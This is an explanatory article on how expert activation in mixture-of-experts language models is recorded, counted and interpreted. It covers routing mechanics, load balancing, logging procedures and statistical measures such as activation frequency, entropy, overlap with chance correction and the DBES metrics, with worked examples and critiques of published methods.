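# Expert activation patterns in sparse language models: how to measure, draw and interpret them

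## What is a sparse language model, and what does its router record?

A sparse language model, or mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text it processes. Every sparse layer contains many small networks side by side, called experts, and a far smaller component, the router, which selects a few of them. Developers adopted this design to save computation. Anyone running the model can record each selection, for instance "experts 12 and 40, in layer 9, for the word *court*". Researchers count these selections, draw them as heat maps and interpret them as signs that different experts do different work.

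### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps two or three thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state.

Each layer changes a token's hidden state twice. An attention step first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately. Both steps add their result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that this additive structure lets researchers split the final hidden state into contributions from individual components. After the last layer, the model converts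 the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Sparse models differ from ordinary, "dense" models in their feed-forward networks. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network of every layer. A sparse model replaces this network with several parallel ones, called experts. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an expert's usual structure in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*. Two matrices turn the incoming vector into a list of intermediate values, called neurons, and another matrix turns the neurons back into a vector of the original size. Each expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons.

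*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares a dense and a sparse model that both used 1.3 billion parameters per token, although the sparse one stored 6.9 billion in total. The sparse model matched the dense model's final performance after training on about a third as many tokens. This still took roughly half as many hours, because the extra stored parameters slowed each training step.

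### One sparse layer, step by step

Let *h* be the hidden state that enters the layer, *N* the number of experts and Eᵢ(*h*) the output of expert *i*. The router is a linear map with one learned vector wᵢ per expert. Each expert's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state, sᵢ = wᵢ · *h*, and some models add a constant to it.

Top-k selection then keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. The model converts the scores of these experts into positive numbers gᵢ, the routing weights, and computes the layer's output as a weighted sum:

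y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(*h*), summed over the *k* selected experts

The product gᵢEᵢ(*h*) is the expert's contribution, the vector it adds to the hidden state. The other experts do not run at all.

Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. Most use the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Others apply a sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, and then normalise the results (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*). Among models that use softmax, OLMoE computes it over all the experts in the layer, whereas the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compute it over the selected experts only. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) gives a reason why a designer might prefer to normalise after selection. When the router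 spreads its probability over many experts, the selected few hold little of it, and the layer's output shrinks unless their weights are normalised.

In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers, *h* = (1, 2), and the layer has four experts, with *k* = 2. The example omits the rescaling that real models apply to *h* before routing.

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Softmax over all four | Softmax over the selected two | Sigmoid, normalised over the selected two |
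|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.14 | – | – |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | – | – |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, so they are the active experts whichever formula the model uses for the weights. The weights vary a good deal between formulas, so a difference in raw routing weights between two models can reflect a difference in formula. Counts of how often each expert is selected do not have this problem.

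Suppose expert 1 returns (0.1, 0.2) and expert 3 returns (3, −1). With weights of 0.73 and 0.27, their contributions are (0.07, 0.15) and (0.81, −0.27). The layer adds the sum, (0.88, −0.12), to the hidden state, which moves from (1, 2) to (1.88, 1.88). Expert 3 moved the hidden state about five times as far as expert 1 did, even though expert 1 had the higher score and the larger weight.

The router's record for this token and layer contains the expert numbers 1 and 3 and, if the researcher keeps them, the scores and weights. It does not contain the experts' outputs, so it does not show the imbalance between their contributions. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and experts. Each layer numbers its experts separately, so expert 3 in one layer has no relation to expert 3 in another.

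### Shared experts and load balancing

Two additions to this basic layer affect what a count can mean. One is the shared expert, which processes every token without being selected by the router. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that shared experts reduce duplication. Tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts each learn it. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once, which lets the others, the routed experts, specialize in what is particular to their tokens.

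Muennighoff and colleagues tested a shared expert and found that it made the model slightly worse. They compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs one more. The change cuts the number of possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495, and they suspect that this lost flexibility cancels the benefit. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models dropped the shared experts of their predecessor, but Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the subject of *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), has one again. A shared expert is active for every token by design, so its activation reveals nothing about the text and should be left out of activation counts.

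The other addition is load balancing, which pushes the router during training to use all experts about equally. Dai and colleagues give two reasons for it. Without it, a router may keep choosing the same few experts while the rest never get enough training, a failure known as routing collapse. Also, when the experts sit on different chips, one overloaded expert delays all the others. According to ElKady and colleagues, collapse reinforces itself because experts that do well early attract more tokens, learn more from them and so attract still more.

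The usual remedy is an extra penalty in the training objective. For each expert, let fᵢ be the fraction of tokens that the router sends to it and Pᵢ the average probability that the router assigns to it. The penalty is

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all N experts

In a layer with four experts and *k* = 2, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 2. If every token goes to the same two experts, each with half of the probability, the penalty doubles to 4. OLMoE's training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and adds it to the next-token prediction loss. When Muennighoff and colleagues left the penalty out of a test run, the router in the first sparse layer at first sent every token to a single expert. It later started using a second, but the others remained "dead weights" that took up memory without being used.

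Balancing sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well. It also affects the counts from a finished model, which reflect the balancing as well as the text.

### Four models that recur

Much of the research on activation patterns relies on a few small models whose weights anyone can download. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, ran experiments on four of them, and their figures match the developers' where both exist. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, add that the lowest layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite is dense and has no router, which matters for counting.

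| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (*k*) | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Selections per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9B / 1.3B | 128 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5B / 3.3B | 384 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (26 sparse) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16B / 2.4B | 156 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9B / 3.6B | 96 |

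OLMoE is especially useful because its developers also released the training data and a saved copy of the model from every 5,000 training steps, so researchers can track how routing changes during training. None of the four is among the most capable models in late 2026, and newer designs divide each layer into more, smaller experts. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 routed experts per layer and selects 8.

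### Where the word "expert" comes from

The term "expert" is older than sparse language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a set of small networks to tell vowels apart. They showed that the learning procedure divided the task into subtasks, each easy enough for a very simple "expert" network. A "gating network", a precursor of the router, chose which expert to use for each case.

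Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, then examined which inputs went to each expert. Their data came from 75 speakers pronouncing ten vowels. When the gating network received only the sound frequencies, one expert handled all four front vowels in every simulation. When it received the speaker's identity instead, the experts split the speakers roughly into men, women and children, although nobody had supplied those categories. In a typical run, one expert received 27 of the 32 men and another received 13 of the 15 children. The women were more scattered, and no expert received more than 12 of the 28. Their table of these shares is an early example of an activation count, and the experts in it do appear specialized.

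The gating network of 1990 resembles a modern language model less than the shared vocabulary suggests. By the end of training, it gave nearly all the weight to one expert for each case, and experts that were not needed faded out. The vowel data also had a few natural groups. In OLMoE, eight experts process every token, 64 experts have to cover everything people write, and load balancing keeps all of them in use. The word "expert" still leads readers to expect specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry. ElKady and colleagues warn against this picture of ready-made modules such as "the code expert", and Grootendorst, in *A Visual Guide to Mixture of Experts (MoE)*, mentions that some people consider the term misleading.

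### Why auditors want this signal

People who audit a model to find the cause of a failure or to check that it is safe to deploy want to see how it reaches its answers. Hidden states hold that information, but they are hard to read. For one token, Qwen3-30B-A3B produces 48 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each, or about 98,000 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. The routing record for the same token has 384 numbers, each identifying an expert.

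Obtaining those numbers takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. They are also discrete. An expert either ran or did not, so researchers don't have to decide how strong an activation must be to count. Herbst and colleagues contrast this kind of analysis with methods that require training an additional network for every layer, which takes a lot of computation. The record also carries information about the input. Wang and colleagues cite security research that treats expert usage as a leak that could let an observer learn about a user's query.

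Easily recorded data has misled the field before. Engmann and colleagues point to attention weights, which are as easy to record as router decisions and which many researchers took as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that these weights do not predict what happens when one alters the corresponding inputs.

### Selection, computation and dependence

Suppose an expert is active for 40% of the tokens in a Swahili sample and 5% of those in an English one. If the samples are large and varied enough, these counts show routing specialisation, meaning that the router selects this expert more often for some inputs than for others.

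An expert is functionally specialised if it computes something distinctive, and selection alone does not show that it does. Selection gives an expert only the opportunity to process a token, as Herbst and colleagues put it, and its output may be close to zero. An expert selected for Swahili may also perform the same computation as another selected for English. Lo and colleagues raise the same question about whole models, asking whether the experts are distinct modules or "a simple ensemble of homogeneous experts". Answering this requires examining the experts' outputs.

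Removing the expert may also leave the Swahili predictions intact, however unusual its work was, if the remaining experts can compensate. An expert that activates equally often on every kind of text might still be indispensable. Engmann and colleagues describe inferring dependence from routing counts as a leap from association to intervention. Counts show only what occurs together in a running model, so testing for dependence requires deliberately changing the model.

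The standard intervention is ablation: removing a component, or setting its output to zero, and measuring the effect. Engmann and colleagues set the output of one active expert to zero for one token and compare the model's loss on the next token before and after. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows, so a rise of 0.1 means this probability has fallen by about a tenth.

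A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) attribute polysemanticity to models representing more features than they have dimensions, so that features have to share dimensions. A whole expert can also be polysemantic, because it contains many neurons. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

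A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to untangle such mixtures. It represents a hidden vector as a few active features from a large dictionary, and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from those features. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, which lets researchers describe the tokens that reach an expert much more precisely than labels like "law" or "code" do. Researchers still disagree about what experts specialise in. Muennighoff and colleagues report specialisation by domain, Herbst and colleagues report narrow tasks, and Lasy and colleagues report collections of unrelated features.

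## How is expert activation measured?

Measuring expert activation starts with a log of the router's choices. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Collect documents for each condition, for example legal texts and computer code, and number the documents.
2. Attach a hook to the router of every sparse layer. A hook is a short function that copies a component's output each time the component runs.
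3. Run the model on the documents. For each token and layer, store the document number, the *k* selected experts and their routing weights. If there is room, store the scores of all *N* experts too.
4. Drop the tokens that should not count, such as padding.
5. For each condition, layer and expert, count the tokens for which the expert is active and divide by the number of tokens.
6. Compare the conditions, and estimate how far the result would move with a different sample of documents.

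*MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a browser tool that displays such logs for three models. The logging hooks store the selected experts, the routing weights and the full softmax distribution over all experts, so users can also see which experts narrowly missed selection.

A log of only the selected experts is much smaller than a log of every router score. OLMoE makes 128 selections per token, and each expert's number fits in one byte, so the selections for a million tokens take up 128 megabytes. Storing all 1,024 scores per token, at two bytes each, takes about 2 gigabytes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures are 384 megabytes and 12 gigabytes.

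### Decisions that change the counts

Two researchers can follow these steps on the same model and get different answers, because several decisions are left to them.

Studies differ in which tokens they count. Muennighoff and colleagues count every token of their text samples, while *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) by default uses only the last token of each prompt. That token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, so it is a reasonable choice for studying how a model treats a question as a whole. But if every prompt ends with the same words, the last token is always the same, and different subjects will look more alike than they would if all tokens were counted.

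Another choice is whether to use existing text or text that the model generates. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of metrics and test questions for comparing large sparse models, logs the tokens that each model writes in its answers. Two models answer the same question in different words, so their expert counts can differ because of wording as well as routing. Feeding both models the same fixed text removes the difference in wording.

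Tokens unrelated to the subject can also dilute a comparison. Software that processes several texts at once fills up the shorter ones with padding, and the router may select experts for the padding too. Chat models wrap each prompt in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark who is speaking. If an expert is active for 30% of law tokens, 10% of code tokens and 12.5% of template tokens, adding ten template tokens to each 20-token prompt changes the measured frequencies to 24% for law and 11% for code, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 13. The first token of a text has no context before it, so its routing depends on that token alone. This hardly matters in a long document, but the first token makes up 5% of a 20-token prompt.

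Some researchers also separate domain-specific tokens from common ones. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) gives each token an importance score and treats the top-scoring share as domain-specific. The paper found shares between 15% and 50% effective, which is a wide range for a setting that determines which tokens are counted.

The last decision is what to store when a model balances its experts with a bias instead of a penalty. Training raises the bias of an underused expert and lowers that of an overused one. In DeepSeek-V3, the router selects experts by score plus bias but computes their routing weights from the score alone. Suppose one place is left, and two experts have scores of 0.60 and 0.55 and biases of 0 and 0.10. The router selects the second expert, because its total is 0.65 against 0.60, but computes its weight from 0.55. A researcher who stores only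 the scores and works out the top *k* afterwards will log the wrong expert, so it is safer to store the selection itself.

### Frequencies and weights

The basic measure is the activation frequency. For expert *i* and domain *D*,

fᵢ(D) = (tokens from *D* for which expert *i* is active) / (all tokens from *D*)

Activation frequency is how often the router picks a given expert for a given kind of text. Each token activates *k* of a layer's *N* experts, so the frequencies in a layer add up to *k*, and if all experts were used equally, each would have a frequency of *k*/*N*. This uniform baseline is 8/64 = 12.5% in OLMoE, 8/128 = 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2/8 = 25% in Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with eight large experts per layer. Muennighoff and colleagues call the measure "domain specialization" and plot it against the uniform baseline, as does *MoE Lens* (2026). Raman and colleagues call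 it the activation rate and also offer a "normalized rate", which divides it by *k*. OLMoE's baseline is 1.6% on that scale, so two charts can be compared directly only if their axes use the same measure.

An expert can be above the baseline in one domain without specializing in it, since it may be just as active in the others. Raman and colleagues therefore also compute a specialization score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of an expert's rate in one domain to its average rate over all six domains. (Their printed formula has a plus sign where the description calls for division.) A score of 1 means the expert's rate in that domain is twice its average. The average includes the domain itself, so the score cannot exceed log₂ 6, or about 2.6, even for an expert active in only one domain.

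Activation frequency ignores the routing weights. Researchers average these in two ways, which answer different questions. Engmann and colleagues average an expert's weight over the tokens for which it is active, to see how strongly the router favours it once selected. *The Illusion of Specialization* averages the full softmax value over all tokens, including those for which the expert never ran:

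cᵢ(D) = average of gᵢ(*h*) over the tokens sampled from *D*

The paper calls this the Expert Contribution Index, but it contains no information about the expert's output. Experts that behave very differently can also have the same average over all tokens. If unselected experts count as zero, an expert that is active for 40% of tokens with a weight of 0.05 has an average of 0.02, and so does one that is active for 5% of tokens with a weight of 0.40.

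Activation frequency is the probability of the expert given the domain. People often misread it as the probability of the domain given the expert, which also depends on how much text from each domain is in the sample. For example, the expert from the previous section is active for 40% of Swahili tokens and 5% of English ones. In a sample with 10,000 tokens of each language, 89% of the tokens it receives are Swahili. If the sample instead has 10,000 Swahili tokens and 190,000 English ones, the expert receives 4,000 Swahili and 9,500 English tokens, so only 30% are Swahili. The router behaves identically in both cases. Someone reading the tokens that reach this expert in ordinary web text would probably not notice its preference for Swahili.

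One way to correct for common words is to rank an expert's tokens by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a token's share among the expert's tokens to its share in the whole sample. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses this ranking to select each expert's ten most typical tokens. However, a very rare token can top the ranking after appearing only once or twice by chance.

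### From raw counts to an interval

The following invented example has one layer with eight experts and *k* = 2. The sample has 20 legal documents and 20 code documents of 50 tokens each, which gives 1,000 tokens and 2,000 selections per domain. The uniform baseline is 25%.

| Expert | Law count | Code count | Law frequency | Code frequency | Difference (points) | Share of its tokens from law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
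| 1 | 400 | 390 | 40% | 39% | +1 | 50.6% |
| 2 | 300 | 180 | 30% | 18% | +12 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 260 | 250 | 26% | 25% | +1 | 51.0% |
| 4 | 240 | 250 | 24% | 25% | −1 | 49.0% |
| 5 | 230 | 240 | 23% | 24% | −1 | 48.9% |
| 6 | 220 | 230 | 22% | 23% | −1 | 48.9% |
| 7 | 200 | 210 | 20% | 21% | −1 | 48.8% |
| 8 | 150 | 250 | 15% | 25% | −10 | 37.5% |

Ranking experts by how often they activate on law text would put expert 1 first, even though it activates about as often on code. Expert 2 has the largest difference in frequency between law and code. The differences across all experts add up to zero because every token activates exactly two experts, so if one expert's frequency rises, the frequency of at least one other must fall.

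How reliable is the 12-point difference for expert 2? The textbook formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions is

SE = √( f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂ )

For activation frequencies of 0.30 and 0.18, each measured on 1,000 tokens, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 8 to 16 points.

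This formula assumes that the 1,000 tokens are independent observations, but they are not, because tokens in one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, and each hidden state carries information from earlier tokens. *DBES* reports that in Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at least one expert stays active throughout five consecutive tokens in about 3% of cases. If each token's experts were independent of its neighbours', the figure would be about 0.09%, some 32 times lower.

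Two versions of the example show how this affects the interval. In the first, expert 2 is active for 15 tokens in each of the 20 legal documents. In the second, it is active for 30 tokens in each of ten documents, all patents, and for none in the other ten. Both versions give 300 activations and a frequency of 30%. But in the second, the frequency depends heavily on the share of patents in the sample, and there are only 20 documents from which to estimate that share.

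Resampling whole documents, a form of the bootstrap, corrects for this. A program draws 20 legal documents at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for code, recomputes the difference and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If expert 2 is active for exactly nine tokens in every code document, the second version of the example gives an interval from 0 to 24 points. Nearly all values in this interval mean that expert 2 is selected more often for law, but the interval includes zero, so the same counts no longer rule out that the router selects expert 2 equally often for law and code in general.

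Collecting more documents would help much more than collecting more tokens from the same ones. The domain comparison in *MoEXViz* uses five prompts per domain, and Raman and colleagues describe its patterns as examples, not definitive evidence.

Comparing many experts can also produce false positives. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers. If researchers compute a separate 95% interval for each expert's difference between two domains, about 51 experts would appear to differ even if none did. If they then pick out the expert with the largest difference, they will also overestimate that difference. Choosing experts on one half of the documents and measuring them on the other half avoids this overestimate.

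Individual tokens often appear only a few times. When Muennighoff and colleagues measure how often a token goes to a given expert, they leave out tokens that appear fewer than ten times. Even if all ten appearances of a token go to the same expert, the 95% interval for the true share extends down to 69%, and that assumes the appearances are independent.

### How unevenly a layer uses its experts

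Other measures summarise a whole layer in one number. Entropy measures how widely the selections spread. Dividing each activation frequency by *k* gives shares pₑ that add up to 1, and

H = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ, summed over all experts

The entropy H reaches its maximum, ln *N*, when all experts are used equally. e^H is easier to interpret, because it is the number of equally used experts that would give the same entropy. In the example, H is 2.04 for law and 2.06 for code, which corresponds to 7.7 and 7.8 of the eight experts. The two values are almost the same, although experts 2 and 8 are used quite differently in the two domains. Entropy does not depend on which experts are used, so even two domains that share no experts can have equal entropies.

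Entropy is measured on a logarithmic scale, which can make routing look more even than it is. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a routing entropy of 4.92 in the last layer of a model with 1,024 experts per layer, and describes it as approaching the maximum of 6.93. But e^4.92 is about 137, so a layer that used 137 of its 1,024 experts equally and the others not at all would have the same entropy.

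Researchers also use "entropy" for the spread of the router's probabilities for a single token. This entropy can fall while the entropy of expert use across a text rises. A router may give a few experts nearly all the probability for each token and still use all experts equally over a long text.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is an alternative:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ cᵢ)

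Here cᵢ can be an expert's activation frequency or its mean routing weight, and the choice changes the maximum of G. In both cases, G is 0 when cᵢ is the same for every expert. With activation frequencies, G cannot exceed 1 − *k*/*N*, because an expert cannot be active for more than 100% of tokens. In OLMoE this maximum is 0.875, which the layer would reach if the same eight experts processed every token. With mean weights, G can come close to 1. *The Illusion of Specialization* uses mean weights when it reports values near 0.9 for OLMoE as evidence of a dominant committee of experts. Those values are not comparable with Gini coefficients of counts, such as the 0.29 to 0.56 in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Like entropy, G does not show which experts are used most.

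### Overlap, and how much of it is chance

To find out whether two tokens or two domains use the same experts, researchers compare sets. The Jaccard overlap of sets A and B is the number of experts in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For two sets of *k* experts that share *o* of them, this equals *o*/(2*k* − *o*).

Some overlap occurs by chance. Two random sets of eight experts from OLMoE's 64 share one expert on average, because each of the eight experts in the second set has a probability of 8/64 of also being in the first, and 8 × 8/64 = 1. In general, two random sets of *k* experts from *N* share *k*²/*N* on average. One shared expert gives a Jaccard overlap of 1/15, or 0.067, while the mean Jaccard overlap across all possible draws is 0.071. About 32% of random pairs share no expert, 42% share one and 26% share two or more.

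The chance level depends strongly on the model. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a Jaccard overlap of 14.3% between the experts that process "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank", at each of the first two stages it examines. It concludes that the same word activates completely different experts in different contexts, but for sets of equal size, an overlap of 14.3% means that a quarter of the experts in each set are the same. With eight or fewer of 1,024 experts selected, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 1%. The context clearly changes the routing, but much of the word's own influence remains.

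Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, correct for chance with a formula equivalent to Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters:

κ = (*o* − *k*²/*N*) / (*k* − *k*²/*N*)

A value of 1 means identical sets and 0 means no more overlap than chance, so different models can be compared. Raman and colleagues list the experts that biomedical and legal prompts activate most in the final layer of three models, and count how many differ. Applying the correction to their counts gives the following results.

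| Model | Experts, selected / total | Differing between the domains | Shared | Shared by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 6 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| JetMoE-8B | 2 / 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 / 64 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

Raman and colleagues describe the domains as diverging in all three models. That fits OLMoE, where the overlap is hard to distinguish from chance, but in DeepSeek-MoE-16B the two domains' sets of experts overlap far more than two random sets would.

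The correction assumes that the router uses all experts equally often. If it uses some more than others, two unrelated tokens will share more than *k*²/*N* experts on average. The expected number is then the sum of the squared activation frequencies, Σ fᵢ². Suppose eight of OLMoE's experts are each active for half of all tokens and the other 56 divide the rest evenly. Two unrelated tokens then share 2.3 experts on average instead of 1, and κ is 0.18 when it should be 0. Olson and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing sentence pairs that use a word in the same sense with pairs that use it in different senses, all within the same model, so uneven use inflates the overlap for both kinds of pair.

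Set overlap also ignores rank and margin, so an expert that falls out of the set by dropping from eighth to ninth place counts the same as one that drops from first to last.

Muennighoff and colleagues use two related measures. Router saturation is the share of the experts selected for a token at one point in training that are still selected for it at the end. Random routing in OLMoE would give 12.5%. Co-activation is the share of expert *i*'s tokens for which expert *j* is also active. Uniform random selection would give 7/63, or about 11%, because expert *i* takes one of the eight places, leaving seven for the other 63 experts.

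### Distances between distributions

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares all the experts' shares at once instead of only the top few. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(e) log₂ ( P(e)/Q(e) )

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the worked example, the divergence between law and code is only 0.010, although expert 2's frequency is two-thirds higher for law than for code. Because the divergence averages over the whole layer, it can be small even when one expert activates much more often for one domain, if the other seven activate about equally often for both.

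Published values are often not comparable because papers scale the measure differently. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports its square root, which has the mathematical properties of a distance and would turn 0.010 into 0.10. *RA-MoE* (2026) divides the measure by the gap between the maximum possible entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions. In the example, this gap is 0.044 because both domains use the experts almost evenly, so the result rises to 0.23.

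*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares several domains at once using mutual information, which measures how much an expert's selection reveals about the domain. The paper normalizes it so that 0 means every domain uses the experts identically and 1 means the selected expert always identifies the domain. For two equally large domains, the value before normalization equals their Jensen-Shannon divergence, so in the example a single selection supplies 1% of the information needed to tell law from code. The many selections in a long document can together identify its domain far more reliably. The paper also reports that a layer can use its experts evenly overall while each domain has clear preferences. For example, an expert that is active for 35% of law tokens and 15% of code tokens matches a 25% baseline when equal numbers of tokens from the two domains are pooled.

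Herbst and colleagues measure what kinds of token each expert receives. They sort the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens and compute the share of each expert's tokens that falls into each cluster. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's shares and the layer's base rate, which is the average of these shares over all experts in the layer. The base rate matters because words like "the" and "of" are so common in English that nearly every expert processes many of them.

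A small sample produces a positive divergence even if an expert has no preference, because random fluctuations never cancel out exactly. To correct for this, Herbst and colleagues simulate an expert that receives the same number of tokens, drawn at random from the base rate, and subtract its average score. The correction is larger for experts that receive fewer tokens. In a sample of a million tokens and 5,000 equally common clusters, an OLMoE expert with the average load receives 125,000 tokens and would score about 0.007 by chance. An expert that is active for only 1% of tokens receives 10,000 and would score about 0.12, which is more than the 0.10 that Herbst and colleagues report as the routing score of one expert at this resolution. Without the correction, experts would look like specialists merely because they are rarely used. The simulation draws each token independently, though, so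 it understates the noise in a sample that consists of a few long documents.

### The DBES metrics

*DBES*, published in May 2026, combines several of these ideas into a standard set. It tests models on nine collections of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and programming.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Routing specialization | KL divergence of a domain's expert shares from perfectly even use, averaged over layers |
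| Normalized effective rank | (Σσ)² / Σσ², divided by the number of layers or of experts, whichever is smaller; σ are the singular values of the table of expert shares, with one row per layer |
| Domain isolation | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's table of shares and those of the other domains |
| Routing stiffness | Average product of the router's outputs and random signs (+1 or −1) |
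| N-gram expertise | Share of runs of *n* consecutive tokens in which at least one expert stays active throughout |
| Group n-gram expertise | The same for groups of experts instead of single ones |

Routing specialization is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy. It therefore measures how unevenly experts are used within one domain, whether or not that unevenness is specific to the domain. In the worked example, expert 1 raises the score for both law and code. Domain isolation compares domains directly, so it is closer to what most people mean by specialization, but it depends on which other domains are in the set.

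Effective rank is meant to show how varied the combinations of experts are, but it compares rows from different layers, whose expert numbers are unrelated. For example, if two layers have two experts each and both always use their first expert, the score is 0.5. Swapping the numbers of the two experts in the second layer doubles the score to 1, even though the model still computes the same thing.

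The stiffness score is even harder to interpret. The random signs don't depend on the router, so the average in the published formula is zero for every possible router. *DBES* nevertheless reports small positive values, around 0.00002 for all five models it tests, and presents them as a sign of highly specialised routing. In its own check on one Qwen3 model, the score is 0.00004 with 500 samples, 0.00002 with 1,000 and 0.00001 with 2,000. *DBES* describes this as convergence, but the score halves each time the sample doubles, which shows that it depends on sample size.

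N-gram expertise is more useful because it captures token order, which all the frequency-based measures discard. Its absolute values are low (below 1% over ten tokens in every model tested), so it needs a baseline.

*DBES* presents an experiment with a Qwen3-30B model as evidence that the metrics are useful in practice. The researchers used the stiffness and group n-gram scores to choose experts for medicine and law, then trained the router to prefer them for text from those fields. Accuracy in the two fields rose from 66% to 94%. Training on 4.5 billion tokens of medical and legal text would probably raise accuracy whichever experts they chose, so this result alone is weak evidence that the metrics are useful.

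### A testbed with a known answer

None of these measures can be checked against a right answer in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows how its router should divide tokens among the experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) provides a setting where there is a good answer to compare with. Earlier researchers had done this with synthetic data, but it was unclear whether their findings carried over to real language. Falke and colleagues instead train small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. These languages use different scripts, so a single token is usually enough to identify its language, which is its domain.

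The models have one sparse layer with 32 experts and *k* = 4, which allows four experts for each of the eight languages. A reference router enforces this division by blocking the experts assigned to other languages. It does so only for tokens that clearly belong to one language, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in all of them. To find these tokens, the researchers trained a classifier to guess each token's language and ranked the tokens by the classifier's confidence. Applying the rule to every token gave worse predictions than letting the router learn freely, but applying it only to the most distinctive half and leaving the rest to the router gave better predictions than any of the learned routers they tested.

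Two metrics then describe how a learned router compares with this reference:

Routing purity = average over experts of (the expert's tokens from its most common domain / all the expert's tokens)

Expert utilisation = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N), where fᵢ here is expert *i*'s share of all selections

Purity is the probability of the domain given the expert, counting only the distinctive tokens. Using equal amounts of text per language removes the sample-size problem described above. With eight equal domains, an expert with no preference scores 1/8, and one that receives tokens from only one language scores 1. Utilisation accompanies purity because a layer could have perfect purity if it sent each language to one expert group and left other experts almost idle. Utilisation reaches 1 when all experts receive the same number of tokens.

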